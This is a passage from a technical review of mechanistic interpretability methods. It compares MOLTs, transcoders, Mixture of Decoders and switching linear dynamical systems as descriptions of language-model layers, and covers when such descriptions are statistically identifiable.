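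Both methods have the same total number of parameters, but a MOLT uses many more of them on each token. A transcoder with 830 active features would also reconstruct the layer much better than one with ten. We therefore can't tell from the published comparison whether linear maps are better units than features or simply bigger ones. Plotting the error against the total rank in use would help to distinguish these possibilities. So would counting the bits needed to describe each output, which Fel and colleagues did for block dictionaries.

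The sparsity penalty also favours large units. Using 100 rank-one transforms together, each with strength 1 and a gate value of 1, incurs a penalty of 100. If their directions are all at right angles, a single rank-100 transform that computes the same map has a Frobenius norm of √100, so its penalty is only 10. Training can therefore lower the penalty by combining transforms that are often active together, whether or not they function as a unit in the MLP.

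A low reconstruction error may also matter less than it seems. Shabalin and Piotrowski built replacements from the most active neurons in each MLP, with a learned linear map applied to their combined output. These replacements matched the model's predictions better than transcoders did, despite a much higher reconstruction error, though they had the advantage of being trained partly to match those predictions. Shabalin and Piotrowski then added a linear map of the layer's input, followed by a gated rank-one map for each neuron, which is closely related to MOLT's transforms. These additions reduced the reconstruction error without improving the match to the model's predictions.

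Counting each transform as one unit is reasonable if a person can understand it as one operation, such as "add 9", but much less reasonable if it combines several hundred unrelated pieces that share a gate.

### What the transforms do

The gates are about as easy to interpret as features. Lindsey and colleagues looked at the text that activated each gate and found that gates in earlier layers tended to select particular tokens, while those in middle and later layers selected more abstract kinds of context. The gates of high-rank transforms were equally easy to interpret. For example, one activated on full stops and another on Spanish text.

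A readable gate tells us when a transform acts. The Spanish one might convert Spanish words into concepts that the model shares between languages, or prepare it to produce Spanish grammar, or do both along with much else. To find out, Lindsey and colleagues trained one SAE on the activations before the MOLT layer and another on those immediately after it. For a feature with direction d_s before the layer and a feature with encoder e_j after it, the strength of the connection through a transform is

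e_j · (U_t V_t d_s)

They searched for the pairs of features with the strongest connections, but the results were hard to interpret. They suspect that interference between overlapping features is the cause. A matrix that connects one pair also creates connections between other pairs that play no role in the computation, and the two features in many of those pairs may never be active on the same text.

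They had more success with attribution graphs, which include only the features active on a particular prompt. A transform has no fixed output direction, so it can't be an ordinary node in the graph as a transcoder feature can. Instead, they labelled each link between two features with the transforms that carried it. Some transforms performed recognisable computations, but many links went through transforms that had no clear function and whose gates opened on common words such as "is" or "Assistant". Other transforms seemed redundant, such as a "France" transform that connected a "France" feature to a "Paris" feature.

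The redundant cases make it hard to divide the work between features and transforms. If the "France" feature and the "France" transform are always active together, we can't tell from the text which one carries the information. Lindsey and colleagues also acknowledge that the labelled graphs are more unwieldy than ordinary ones. But they think transforms might help explain what SAEs miss. A concept too rare to have its own feature might result from a common transform acting on a common feature, and the pair would then describe it. They had not yet tested this.

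Lindsey and colleagues presented this work as a preliminary update and asked others to follow up. No independent test of MOLTs seems to have appeared since, and Barez and colleagues' November 2026 review still describes the method from the original post. The main results therefore come from one layer of one model and the Jacobians of another.

### One map for every input

Some of a MOLT's advantage may come from a map that is useful on nearly all inputs. A *skip transcoder* tests a simpler way to provide one. It adds a single matrix S to an ordinary transcoder:

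ŷ = S x + c + the sum over i of relu(e_i · x + b_i) d_i

Its Jacobian is S plus the rank-one pieces of the active features. S can have full rank, so the number of active features no longer limits the rank of the whole Jacobian. It still limits the rank of the difference between the Jacobians at two inputs, because S cancels and only the rank-one pieces remain. With 50 features active on each input, that difference has rank at most 100.

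This makes skip transcoders a good rival to MOLTs. If a layer's Jacobians are mostly alike, as those of whole transformer blocks were in the early and late layers that Skifstad and colleagues studied, one shared map and a few features could describe the layer without any regimes. If the maps differ in hundreds of directions between Spanish and English, a skip transcoder will need hundreds of active features to reproduce the difference. Lindsey and colleagues compared the performance of MOLTs only with that of ordinary transcoders, and the MOLTs' more frequently active, higher-rank transforms could be computing part of what S would compute.

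### Mixture of Decoders

Oldfield and colleagues did include skip transcoders when they tested a related method, *Mixture of Decoders* (MxD), in *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*. An MxD has tens of thousands of linear maps, called *experts*, and only K of them are active on each token:

y = the sum over active experts n of a_n W_n z

Here a_n is the strength of expert n's gate, and z is the list of hidden unit values that an ordinary MLP would compute from x, with the nonlinear function applied.

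Giving every expert its own matrix would be impossibly expensive. The version for the smallest GPT-2 has 21,490 experts, each turning 3,072 hidden units into 768 outputs, so separate matrices would require about 51 billion numbers. The experts therefore share one base matrix, B, and each has only a list c_n of 768 numbers that rescale the outputs:

W_n = diag(c_n) · B

The matrix diag(c_n) has the numbers in c_n on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. With this form, B and all the rescaling lists contain about 19 million numbers. The complete layer, including its gates and the weights that compute z, has 37.7 million, the same number as a transcoder with 24,576 features.

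The paper's rank lemma follows from this form. If c_n has no zero entries, diag(c_n) is invertible, and multiplying by an invertible matrix doesn't change rank, so every expert has the same rank as B. MOLT's transforms, by comparison, have their own directions but limited rank.

Full rank is a less impressive property here than it sounds, because the experts have very little freedom. Since B z is the same for all of them, the whole layer simplifies to

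y = s * (B z), where s = the sum over active experts n of a_n c_n

and * means multiplying entry by entry. An expert can stretch, shrink or reverse each number in B z, but it can't move information from one output to another. If B z is (4, 2), for instance, an expert can turn it into (8, −2) but has no general way to swap the two numbers. It couldn't rotate activations one way for English and another way for Spanish unless the hidden units did most of the work. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that MOLT's separate low-rank matrices encourage more limited and interpretable roles, though they say that more work is needed to compare the two designs.

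Oldfield and colleagues trained 108 replacement layers across GPT-2, Pythia-410M, Pythia-1.4B and Llama-3.2-3B. They measured how well each model still predicted text with the replacement in place, which is a better test than reconstruction error alone. However many components were active, MxDs preserved the predictions better than transcoders and skip transcoders, even though the skip transcoders had slightly more parameters. With fewer active components, MxDs did almost as well as before, while the other methods got worse. MxDs also had reconstruction errors up to ten times smaller.

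The experts also seemed about as specialised as transcoder features. Oldfield and colleagues tested whether the gate of a single expert could identify properties of a text, such as the topic of a news article, and MxDs were competitive with transcoders. To test steering, they increased the contribution of one expert at a time while the model continued the words "Let's talk about". Two language models rated whether the continuations shared a theme and were fluent, and MxDs again did about as well as the alternatives.

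These results don't show that the original layers are mixtures of linear maps of their inputs. The experts are linear in z, the output of a nonlinear function of x, so an MxD with fixed gates is still nonlinear in x. Explaining the layer also requires explaining z, a dense vector of thousands of hidden units like the ones that made the original MLP hard to understand.

The dense hidden units may also explain why MxDs are so accurate. An MxD has the same number of hidden units as the MLP it replaces and usually the same nonlinear function. It could copy the MLP exactly if one expert had a rescaling list of all ones, that expert's gate stayed at 1, and the other experts contributed nothing. This makes its accuracy with few active experts much less surprising. Oldfield and colleagues found that MxDs do learn a shared expert that performs a common base transformation, while the others adjust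 it for particular tokens. MxDs trained without a shared expert were only slightly worse, so direct copying can't be the full explanation, but all the experts in those versions still share B and z.

*Secret mixtures of experts inside your LLM* (2025) offers some evidence that ordinary MLPs can be divided into parts that handle different inputs. It approximates them with *mixture-of-experts* layers, in which a router sends each token to a few smaller networks. The approximation worked well on real activations from language models but not on random Gaussian inputs. The division therefore depends on the structure of the activations as well as on the MLP's weights, and a mixture fitted to ordinary text might fail on activations unlike those it was trained on.

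### Linear maps built into the model

A model that already uses a few linear maps on each token would need no replacement layer. Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, trained language models with such layers in place of their MLPs. Each layer chooses from a large pool of *linear neurons*:

y = the sum over the chosen neurons i of g_i · w_i^out (w_i^in · x)

Each neuron measures the input along one direction, w_i^in, and adds another direction, w_i^out, to the output, with no nonlinear function in between. A gating network scores the neurons, keeps the top eight, and uses their scores as the gates g_i. The full layer sums the outputs of several of these groups, called channels. With the gates frozen, each channel is a linear map of rank at most eight. As in a MOLT, the gates vary with the input, so the layer is not strictly linear even while the same neurons remain active.

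The methods differ in how much an active unit can do:

| Method | One active unit | Limit on the Jacobian's rank with K active units |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoder | A gated output direction | K |
| Sparsely gated linear neurons | A gated rank-one map | K, counted over all channels |
| Skip transcoder | A gated output direction, alongside one map shared by all inputs | Full rank, but only K directions beyond the shared map |
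| MOLT | A gated map of rank 32 to 512 | The sum of the active ranks |
| Mixture of Decoders | A gated rescaling of a shared map from hidden units | Full rank |

Schug's units are therefore closer to sparse features than to regimes, although each gate depends on a different direction from the one its neuron measures. Two inputs can use the same neurons and still get different maps because the gate strengths differ.

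Schug compared layers at four training budgets, with models of up to 4 billion parameters, and found that the linear neurons were competitive with standard MLPs and with mixture-of-experts layers. At the largest budget, a 1.2-billion-parameter model with linear neurons had a perplexity of 18.2 on new text (lower is better). Adding a nonlinear function to the neurons raised it to between 20.6 and 21.1, depending on the function. Selecting the neurons evidently provides enough nonlinearity by itself. These comparisons used the same number of arithmetic operations, but training times may differ because current chips are better suited to dense layers.

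Gates built into the model are also easier to test, because they are part of its mechanism. In a small four-layer model trained on children's stories, Schug looked for tokens with similar gates. The map used for the name "Max" was close to those for other names, and the map for "dog" was close to those for other animals. For "wore", the nearest matches were further away and had no obvious connection.

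Schug then took prompts such as "The turtle was", which the stories usually continue with "slow", and replaced the gates, but not the activations, with those from a prompt about a different noun. This moved the model's prediction part of the way towards the other noun's adjective. Swapping the gates at the noun had more effect than swapping them at "was", which suggests that the layers retrieve the fact when the noun appears. The effect was moderate even when Schug swapped the gates in all four layers, perhaps because the model also stores such facts elsewhere, including in its token embeddings.

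## Whether one regime holds at a time or several combine

An explanation can place each input in exactly one regime, as an MFA does in practice, or let several linear maps add their outputs, as a MOLT does. If only one regime holds at a time, every combination needs its own entry, such as Black and colleagues' cluster for angry emails in Spanish. If maps can combine, the explanation lists each part only once. Which version is shorter depends on how many combinations occur.

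### Counting combinations

The layer in the opening example computes ten differences at once, with 20 inputs and 10 outputs. It has 20 features and 1,024 regimes. Each feature takes 30 numbers to describe (20 for the direction it detects and 10 for the direction it adds), so the features take 600. Each regime's map takes 200 numbers, so the maps take 204,800. An eleventh difference would add two features but double the number of regimes.

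Representations behave the same way. Suppose an activation of 100 numbers is always a sum of three directions from a dictionary of 20. The number of ways to choose the three is

(20 × 19 × 18) / (3 × 2 × 1) = 1,140

There are 1,140 ways to choose three directions from a dictionary of 20. Each choice gives a different three-dimensional subspace, which is the set of points you can reach by combining those three directions. If each direction is a list of 100 numbers, storing the dictionary takes 20 × 100 = 2,000 numbers, while storing three directions separately for every subspace takes 1,140 × 3 × 100 = 342,000.

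This example illustrates a general result about *sparse coding*, which describes each data point with a few directions from a larger dictionary. The point lies in the subspace that its active directions span. If k of the dictionary's F directions are active at a time, the dictionary describes a union of subspaces, one for each choice of k directions. (In an SAE the strengths can't be negative, so each choice covers only a wedge of its subspace.) An MFA also describes a union of flat pieces, but each piece has its own centre and directions. Any sparse dictionary therefore has regimes of a kind, and the disagreement is about whether the regimes share parts.

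If only 12 of the 1,140 combinations ever occur, a list of their 12 subspaces takes 3,600 numbers. That is still more than the dictionary takes, but the list lets each activation be described in fewer bits. Identifying one of 12 equally common combinations takes about 3.6 bits, while identifying one of 1,140 takes about 10.2. If each number takes 16 bits to store, the list gives the shorter total description after about 4,000 activations.

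The dictionary also does not show that these features depend on one another. It permits 1,128 combinations that never happen, and someone who steers the model by turning up one feature alone may create one of them. If a thirteenth combination appears in new text, the dictionary can describe it but the list has no entry for it. In this example, the best description is a hybrid that keeps the 20 shared directions and adds a short table of the combinations in use.

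We can learn very little about whether features combine independently by counting the combinations a real dictionary allows. Choosing 32 active features from 32,768, as in one of the vision dictionaries described earlier, allows about 10^109 combinations. A sample of 10^8 activations can include at most 10^8 of them, so almost every possible combination is absent from the data even if the features are completely independent. We need to know whether the combinations that do occur look like independent choices.

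### Switching models

Researchers who study time series have faced the same choice for decades. A *switching linear dynamical system* (SLDS) follows one linear rule at a time and switches between rules according to a hidden state. If z is the hidden state at step t + 1, the rule is

x_(t+1) = A_z x_t + b_z + noise

Each regime has its own matrix A_z and constant b_z. In the standard version, a table gives the probability of each possible next hidden state given the current one, so the switching does not depend on x. The full model often adds a second equation for data that measure x only indirectly.

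The user normally chooses the number of regimes. Fox, Sudderth and colleagues (2010), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Inference of Switching Linear Dynamical Systems*, infer the number from the data, and their examples include dancing honey bees and a stock index. *On the Identifiability of Regime-Switching Models with Multi-Lag Dependencies* (2026) describes a simpler approach of allowing more regimes than necessary and seeing how many stay in use. Given 15 regimes for recordings of brain activity, the model used eight in the awake condition and five under anaesthesia.

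A switch that ignores x is a poor match for a neural network, whose gates depend on the activation. In *Recurrent Switching Linear Dynamical Systems*, Linderman, Blei and colleagues (2016) let the current x influence the next regime through weighted sums. In the simplest version, the next regime depends only on x, and flat boundaries divide the space into regimes, much as ReLU units do. They tested the method on a simulated point that circles an oval track under four linear rules, each for a different part of the track. The recurrent model recovered the four rules and produced regular laps when they ran it forward. The standard SLDS didn't produce regular laps, because it switches regimes at random times, regardless of the point's position.

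Both models still allow only one regime at a time. *Factorial Hidden Markov Models* (Ghahramani and Jordan, 1997) splits the hidden state into several that act at once. To represent ten two-way switches, a single hidden state needs 1,024 values and a table of 1,048,576 transition probabilities, while ten separate hidden states need only ten tables of four probabilities each. Exact inference is hard because all ten states affect the same data, so their combinations have to be considered. Ghahramani and Jordan therefore developed approximations, and found that the factorial model captured patterns in Bach's chorales that an ordinary model with one hidden state could not.

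Mudrik, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Decomposed Linear Dynamical Systems (dLDS)*, apply the same idea to the linear rules themselves. At each step, the rule is a weighted sum of matrices from a dictionary:

x_t = (c_1t F_1 + c_2t F_2 + … + c_Mt F_M) x_(t−1)

The weights c change over time, and a penalty on their size keeps most of them at or near zero. Another penalty discourages sudden changes. If exactly one weight is 1 and the others are 0, the formula reduces to an SLDS. A MOLT has nearly the same form, but its gates compute the weights from the input.

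### What the models find in known systems

Mudrik and colleagues built a test with two groups of five simulated neurons. Each group had three linear rules of its own and, independently of the other group, either followed one of them or was silent at any moment. The team generated 50 sequences and fitted both dLDS and a recurrent SLDS to them, allowing each model up to 15 rules.

The dLDS recovered all six true rules, each with a correlation of about 1, and its weights showed when each group switched. The recurrent SLDS learned rules that mixed the two groups. At least seven of its rules closely resembled another one, so it jumped between near-duplicates when nothing had changed. Each group has four possible conditions, counting silence, which makes 16 combinations. Fifteen rules would have been just enough to cover all of them except the one in which both groups are silent. The recurrent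 SLDS still failed, because it had to learn every combination separately and could not reuse what it had learned about one group.

Mudrik and colleagues designed these data as a sum of independent parts, so the result shows the disadvantage of allowing only one regime at a time when the parts are independent. It doesn't show that brains or language models have such parts. But a second test is relevant to any network with graded gates. A simulated point moved in a spiral and sped up four times. The dLDS used one rule and increased its weight, while the recurrent SLDS used three regimes and merged the two fastest speeds. If a network applies the same map at different strengths, a model with one fixed map per regime will use several regimes where one scaled map would be enough.

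On real recordings from the worm *C. elegans*, the difference was less clear. The recurrent SLDS closely matched four behaviours that earlier researchers had identified, such as crawling forwards and turning. In some periods it switched back and forth between two of them unrealistically fast, whereas the dLDS weights changed smoothly and also drifted within a single behaviour. Nobody knows the true rules for the worm, so the smoother dLDS description may be better, or its smoothness may partly come from the penalty on sudden changes.

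Artificial networks are a better test because researchers can inspect every weight. Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021), in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, studied recurrent neural networks, which apply the same function F at every time step. They looked for *fixed points*, which are states that F leaves unchanged. Near a fixed point h*, with the external input at its reference value, the network behaves approximately as

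h_t − h* ≈ J (h_(t−1) − h*)

where J is the Jacobian at h*. A second, smaller network learned to choose a suitable fixed point from the current state. Smith and colleagues trained both together, so that switching between these linear approximations would reproduce the recurrent network's behaviour.

In their first task, a recurrent network with 100 units had to remember three values, each either −1 or +1, while new inputs occasionally changed them. It learned eight fixed points, one for each combination of values, so a list of regimes would have eight entries. But Smith and colleagues also measured which inputs had an effect at each fixed point and found that an input mattered only if it would flip the value in its own channel. The other two values made essentially no difference, so three two-way switches explain the eight regimes.

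The second task gave a 128-unit network two noisy signals and told it which one to add up. The network learned a line of fixed points for each context. The two lines never existed together, because the task allows only one context at a time, so one regime holds at a time here. In a third study, Smith and colleagues fitted their model to recordings of 202 neurons in a monkey, covering 2,296 reaching movements under 108 conditions. One linear rule was enough for every step of every trial, even though the method could have used many.

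These results depend partly on the training method. An ordinary network trained on the memory task had stable fixed points for the eight combinations, with unstable points between them. Adding the switching model to the training changed this arrangement, even when Smith and colleagues started from the ordinary network's weights. In the other two studies, adding the switching model barely changed the solutions. Training a switching model alongside a network can therefore make the network more like the explanation. This problem doesn't arise when researchers study language models that have already been trained.

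### Switching models of language models

*Chaos in reason* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of path through a language model's activations. One follows the newest token at a fixed layer as the model writes, and the other follows a single token through the layers. A switching linear dynamical system (SLDS) suits the first kind better, because the same network acts at every step, and the published switching models describe this kind of path. Each layer has its own weights, so a model of the second kind would need separate rules for every layer.

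Carson and Reisizadeh (2025), in *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, recorded final-layer activations at the end of each sentence while eight models worked through reasoning problems, which gave about 40,000 steps from one sentence to the next. They kept the 40 directions in which the activations varied most, which account for about half the variance. When they used a single linear rule to predict the next activation, the errors formed several clusters. They settled on four using standard statistical criteria, and so fitted a switching linear dynamical system (SLDS) with four regimes.

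They then removed one part of the model at a time. R² is the share of variance that a prediction explains, with 1 being perfect:

| Model | R² on new data |
|---|---|
| Four regimes, each with its own linear map, in 40 dimensions | 0.74 |
| Four regimes without the reduction to 40 dimensions | 0.60 |
| One regime in 40 dimensions | 0.58 |
| One linear rule without the reduction | 0.51 |
| Four regimes, each adding only a constant | 0.35 |

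The paper's text gives 0.68 for the full model instead of 0.74, so the exact gain is uncertain. The fairest comparison in the table is with a model that has one regime in the same 40 dimensions, which scores 0.16 lower. Removing the linear maps but keeping the regimes lowers the score by 0.39. Most of the predictive power therefore comes from having a linear map at all, and switching between regimes adds a smaller improvement.

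The regimes also seem to be specific to particular models. An SLDS trained on Llama-2-70B doing arithmetic scored 0.73 on the same model and task, 0.65 on a different task, and 0.48 on Mistral-7B doing arithmetic. Some drop between models is unsurprising, because their coordinates need not match.

Carson and Reisizadeh also used an SLDS to study how Llama-2-70B and Gemma-7B responded to misinformation in a conversation. They chose three regimes: rejecting the false claim, being uncertain, and accepting it. After 50 steps, the SLDS predicted whether the model accepted the claim with 88% accuracy for Llama and 85% for Gemma. Three regimes are natural here because the study concerns only the model's belief in one claim. With several unrelated claims, the model could reject, be uncertain about, or accept each one, and the combinations would multiply as in the memory task.

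Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, compared ordinary language models with versions trained for step-by-step reasoning. They recorded activations from one layer of each model at the end of every sentence, compressed them with a small network, and chose the number of regimes by a criterion that penalises extra parameters. In the effective number of regimes below, those the model rarely uses count for less. The gain is the increase in R² over a single linear rule.

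| Model | Version | Effective regimes, average of four benchmarks | Gain on GSM8K | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | ordinary | 2.60 | 0.062 | 0.072 |
| Qwen 1.5B | reasoning | 5.30 | 0.049 | 0.035 |
| Qwen 14B | ordinary | 3.00 | 0.075 | 0.068 |
| Qwen 14B | reasoning | 5.80 | 0.061 | 0.064 |
| Llama 8B | ordinary | 4.60 | 0.088 | 0.116 |
| Llama 8B | reasoning | 4.65 | 0.039 | 0.042 |

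A pair of 32-billion-parameter models used 5.25 and 5.59 effective regimes. Across individual benchmarks, the number ranged from 2.0 to 7.4.

The gains are real but small. Harrasse and colleagues chose each step's regime using the whole sequence, including later sentences, which could make the model fit better than it would forecast. But this can't easily explain the gains, because when they shuffled the sentences, the switching model did worse than a single linear rule in every case. The regimes therefore depend on the order of the reasoning steps.

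Reasoning models generally used more regimes than ordinary models, but switching improved prediction less for them in all six comparisons. This may be because they stay in each regime longer, which leaves fewer switches to predict. On GSM8K, the reasoning version of Qwen 14B stayed in a regime for an average of 8.0 sentences, compared with 3.2 for the ordinary version. The number of regimes is also a weak measure of structure, because an extra regime can be an exact copy of another without worsening the fit.

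Neither study shows that only one regime holds at a time. Both compared an SLDS with a single linear rule, but neither fitted a factorial model or a sparse sum of rules to the same activations. An SLDS would still beat a single rule if a reasoning model had two hidden states at once, one for the stage of the argument and another for the subject.

Each step also spans a whole sentence, during which the network runs through all its layers once for every token and usually picks some words at random. The matrix A_z summarises the average result of this process, and no layer applies it as a map. Four regimes at the sentence level are therefore compatible with thousands of combinations of features inside each layer.

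### A measurement that could decide

The dispute comes down to whether features remain dependent once we know the regime. Two features i and j are independent within regime r if

P(i and j active, given r) = P(i active, given r) × P(j active, given r)

Suppose 10% of tokens come from text about football. Features for "goal" and "referee" are each active on half of those tokens and on 1% of all others, and the two features are independent within each kind of text.

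| Tokens | Each feature active | Both active, if independent | Both active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Everything else | 1% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| All text | 5.9% | 0.35% | 2.5% |

Across all text, the two features occur together about seven times as often as they would if they were independent. They are independent once we know whether the text is about football. In this case, adding a regime to the dictionary is useful, and one regime at a time is enough.

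Regimes add nothing to a list of features if the features are nearly independent over all text. If features remain strongly dependent within every regime, one regime label is too few. For example, if each regime is a subject, Spanish articles and Spanish verbs would still occur together within football text. Giving each pair of subject and language its own regime would take 50 regimes for ten subjects and five languages. A factorial model, with one hidden state for subject and another for language, would need only 15 labels. To choose between these two approaches, researchers could check whether a second label, shared across all subjects, removes most of the remaining dependence.

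Using many regimes could distort the measurement. With enough of them, dependence always disappears, because a regime containing a single activation has no variation left. A fair test would therefore count the bits needed to describe new activations, including the bits that identify each activation's regime. It should also find the regimes without using the same features, or at least on separate data.

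Sparse autoencoders themselves also make features statistically dependent. If the method allows exactly three of 20 features to be active, two features will occur together 30% less often than independent ones, even if the three are chosen at random. With 32 of 32,768 active, they will occur together only about 3% less often. Absorption is harder to correct for, because it makes a general feature and a narrower one seem to exclude each other although the model uses both. Features that each cover a different stretch of a curve also exclude one another, and someone could easily mistake neighbouring stretches for separate regimes.

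Neither study of reasoning made this measurement, but researchers could make it with existing tools. Shafran and colleagues compared their MFAs with public SAEs for the same layers, so researchers could take the regimes from the MFAs and the features from the SAEs.

This would settle the question only for representation. To run the equivalent test for computation, researchers would predict the layer's Jacobian at each input from the input's regime alone, then check whether adding the active features improves the prediction. If the features don't help, the layer applies one map per regime. If they do, and the same feature changes the Jacobian in the same way across many regimes, the maps are combinations of shared parts.

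## Whether either description can be recovered uniquely

Any such test starts from a set of regimes and a set of features. Two teams could each fit an MFA and an SAE to the same activations, get different regions and different features, and disagree about which description is better.

A statistical model is *identifiable* if only one set of parameters could have produced the observed distribution. Mixture models almost never meet this definition literally, because renumbering the components changes the parameters but not the distribution. Statisticians therefore ask for uniqueness *up to relabelling*. The standard definition, which *An Overview of Mixture Models* (2008) sets out, also ignores differences that come from adding components with probability zero or splitting a component into identical copies.

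Identifiability concerns whether unlimited data would determine a unique answer. Even with an identifiable model, two runs can produce different features because they had too little data or training stopped at a poor solution. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, separate these causes in a theorem. It compares an SAE trained on all the available activations with one trained on a random fraction of them. As the data grow, the two sets of features converge if both runs have the same objective, the samples become large enough to represent that objective accurately, training gets close to the minimum, and every minimum contains the same features. If the last condition, identifiability, fails, more data and better training won't help, because the two runs can reach different solutions that are equally good.

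### When a mixture has only one set of components

Whether a mixture is identifiable depends on the shapes its components can take. Suppose a variable is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2. It could come from one uniform component, or from two equally common ones that cover 0 to 1 and 1 to 2. No amount of data can distinguish these, because

uniform(0, 2) − ½ uniform(0, 1) − ½ uniform(1, 2) = 0

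Yakowitz and Spragins, building on work by Teicher, proved in 1968 that equations like this are the only obstacle. *On the Identifiability of Regime-Switching Models with Multi-Lag Dependencies* restates their result that a family of mixtures is identifiable exactly when its possible components are *linearly independent*. This means that no finite set of different components can sum to zero when each is multiplied by a nonzero constant.

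The proof starts from two mixtures with the same distribution. Subtracting one from the other gives a weighted sum of components that equals zero. If the components are linearly independent, every weight in that sum must be zero, so each component appears in both mixtures with the same probability. Conversely, moving the negative terms of an equation like the one above to the other side gives two different mixtures with the same distribution.

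Gaussian components pass this test, as *A Cramér-Wold theorem for mixtures* (2024) shows for one dimension. If a weighted sum of different Gaussians equals zero everywhere, every weight must be zero. Far enough to the right, the widest Gaussian is overwhelmingly larger than the rest. (If several tie for widest, the largest is the one centred furthest to the right.) The others cannot cancel it, so its weight must be zero, and the same argument then applies to the remaining Gaussians one by one. In higher dimensions, we can project the Gaussians onto a line along which they all remain different.

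An MFA is a mixture of Gaussians, so if activations came from an MFA, unlimited data would determine each component's probability, centre and covariance. A component's directions could still rotate within the subspace they span.

In Llama's region for "National", one local direction separated sports leagues from commissions. A second run could produce the same region with its ten directions mixed together and fit equally well, so naming a single direction requires an extra rule for choosing axes. Rotating the directions doesn't affect Shafran and colleagues' interpretability scores, because the students judged each offset as a whole, and the offset stays the same.

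With very few dimensions, even the subspace can be ambiguous. For example, a single factor analyzer for pairs of numbers with direction (2, 1) and noise variances of 1 and 4 gives each number a variance of 5 and the pair a covariance of 2. Direction (1, 2) with noise variances of 4 and 1 gives the same variances and covariance. This ambiguity is unlikely to matter for Llama's activations, where about 45,000 parameters have to match some 8.4 million distinct entries in the covariance matrix.

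### When the linear maps are unique

Each regime has its own linear map from inputs to outputs, so the closest statistical model is a *mixture of regressions*, in which each component predicts y from x by its own linear rule. The Gaussian result does not cover all such mixtures, although statisticians assumed for years that it did. *Identifiability of Models for Clusterwise Linear Regression* (Hennig, 2000) gives counterexamples.

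A small one has an x that takes only the values 0 and 1, and two equally common lines with the same amount of noise:

| Lines | Values at x = 0 | Values at x = 1 | Values at x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| y = 0 and y = 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| y = x and y = 1 − x | 0 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 2 and −1 |

At x = 0 and x = 1, both pairs of lines predict the same two clusters of y values, so the data don't show which cluster at 0 belongs with which cluster at 1. We could match the clusters by their frequencies if one line were more common than the other, or by adding a few observations at x = 2.

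The example generalises to k lines. Suppose a rival set of k lines fits the data equally well. At each value of x, every line in the first set must meet some line in the rival set. If x takes k + 1 different values, each line must meet one of its k rivals at least twice, and two straight lines that meet twice are the same line. When x has many dimensions, the equivalent requirement is that no k flat surfaces, each with one dimension fewer than the space, contain all the inputs. Determining the maps uniquely therefore takes more varied inputs when an explanation has more regimes.

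Even when we know which inputs belong to a regime, those inputs determine the regime's map only along the directions in which they vary. Suppose every input in a regime has the form (t, t) and the output is 2t. The rules x1 + x2, 2x1 and 3x1 − x2 all fit these inputs perfectly, but for the input (1, 0) they predict 1, 2 and 3.

This problem is large in regions with few local directions. If a regime's inputs lie on a flat piece with ten directions in Llama's 4,096-dimensional space, they determine only about 0.3% of the numbers in a linear map (plus a constant) from that space to itself. Real activations also vary around the flat piece, which gives some information about the remaining numbers, but much less. Steering the model in a direction along which activations from ordinary text rarely vary would therefore rely on the part of the map that the data hardly constrain.

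Unlike most statisticians, interpretability researchers can avoid this problem by running the original layer on any activation they like and computing its Jacobian there. The ambiguity returns if they train a replacement, such as a MOLT, on activations from ordinary text alone, because those activations provide little information about how its transforms should treat unusual directions.

#### Gates that depend on the input

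In a *mixture of experts*, the input determines how likely each linear rule is. A common choice for the gate of expert k is

g_k(x) = exp(u_k · x) / the sum over all experts j of exp(u_j · x)

Adding the same vector to every u_k multiplies the top and bottom of this fraction by the same number, so the fraction stays the same. Setting one of the vectors to zero removes this ambiguity. If experts have identical maps, their combined gate can be split between them in many ways, so the experts' maps must also differ.

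Input-dependent gates also make the lines in the two-line example harder to identify. Suppose the line y = 0 accounts for 70% of the data and y = 1 for 30%. If each line's frequency had to be the same at every input, these percentages would rule out the crossed lines. But the crossed lines reproduce the data exactly if the gate gives y = x a 70% probability at x = 0 and a 30% probability at x = 1.

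Adding maps together is another reason a description may not be unique. If two MOLT transforms always have equal gate values, only the sum of their matrices affects the output, so any part of one matrix could be moved to the other without changing the result. The sparsity penalty will favour some divisions over others, but it is part of the training objective, so the division it favours is not evidence about the layer.

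#### Switching over time and hidden variables

Time series provide extra information because the same rules apply at every step. Balsells-Rodas, Wang and Li (2023) proved in *On the Identifiability of Switching Dynamical Systems* that switching models with Gaussian noise are identifiable under fairly mild conditions. They treated each of the K^T possible sequences of K regimes over T steps as one component of a mixture, then applied the linear independence test.

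The theorem requires regimes to have different starting distributions and to differ in the mean or covariance of the next step for at least some current states. It also requires the mean and covariance to be *analytic* functions of the current state, so their values in any small region determine them everywhere. Linear rules and neural networks with certain smooth activation functions meet this requirement, but ReLU networks generally don't.

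Whether a description is unique can depend on an assumption about the rules that we can't test with the data. Suppose a system chooses at random, with equal probability, between the rules x and −x. Choosing the same way between |x| and −|x| would give the same two possible next values at every point. Both descriptions are possible if the rules can be ReLU networks, because |x| = relu(x) + relu(−x), but only the first is possible if every rule must be linear.

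The 2026 extension, *On the Identifiability of Regime-Switching Models with Multi-Lag Dependencies*, covers rules that depend on several previous steps and shows that the number of regimes is identifiable too. In both theorems, however, each sequence of regimes has a fixed probability, so they don't directly cover a network whose gates depend on the current activation.

Kivva, Rajendran and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information*, combined clouds with linear regions. In their model, hidden variables z follow a Gaussian mixture, and a piecewise linear function f, such as a ReLU network, turns them into data:

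x = f(z) + noise

The data determine both f and the distribution of z, up to one invertible linear map plus a constant, if f is continuous and one-to-one and the distribution of the noise is known. This holds even if the number of clouds is unknown. But the remaining linear map can mix the hidden variables, so identifying individual axes requires stronger assumptions, as it does with factor analyzers. The theorem also applies only if the data came from such a model, which no one has established for language-model activations.

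### Reading a ReLU layer from its boundaries

The theorems so far start from observed data. Someone who can choose the inputs to a ReLU layer can learn much more, because the layer's Jacobian jumps at the boundaries between linear regions, where a hidden unit switches on or off. A careful search for these jumps can locate a unit's boundary. The boundary's orientation gives the direction of the unit's input weights, and the size and form of the jump give the unit's output direction.

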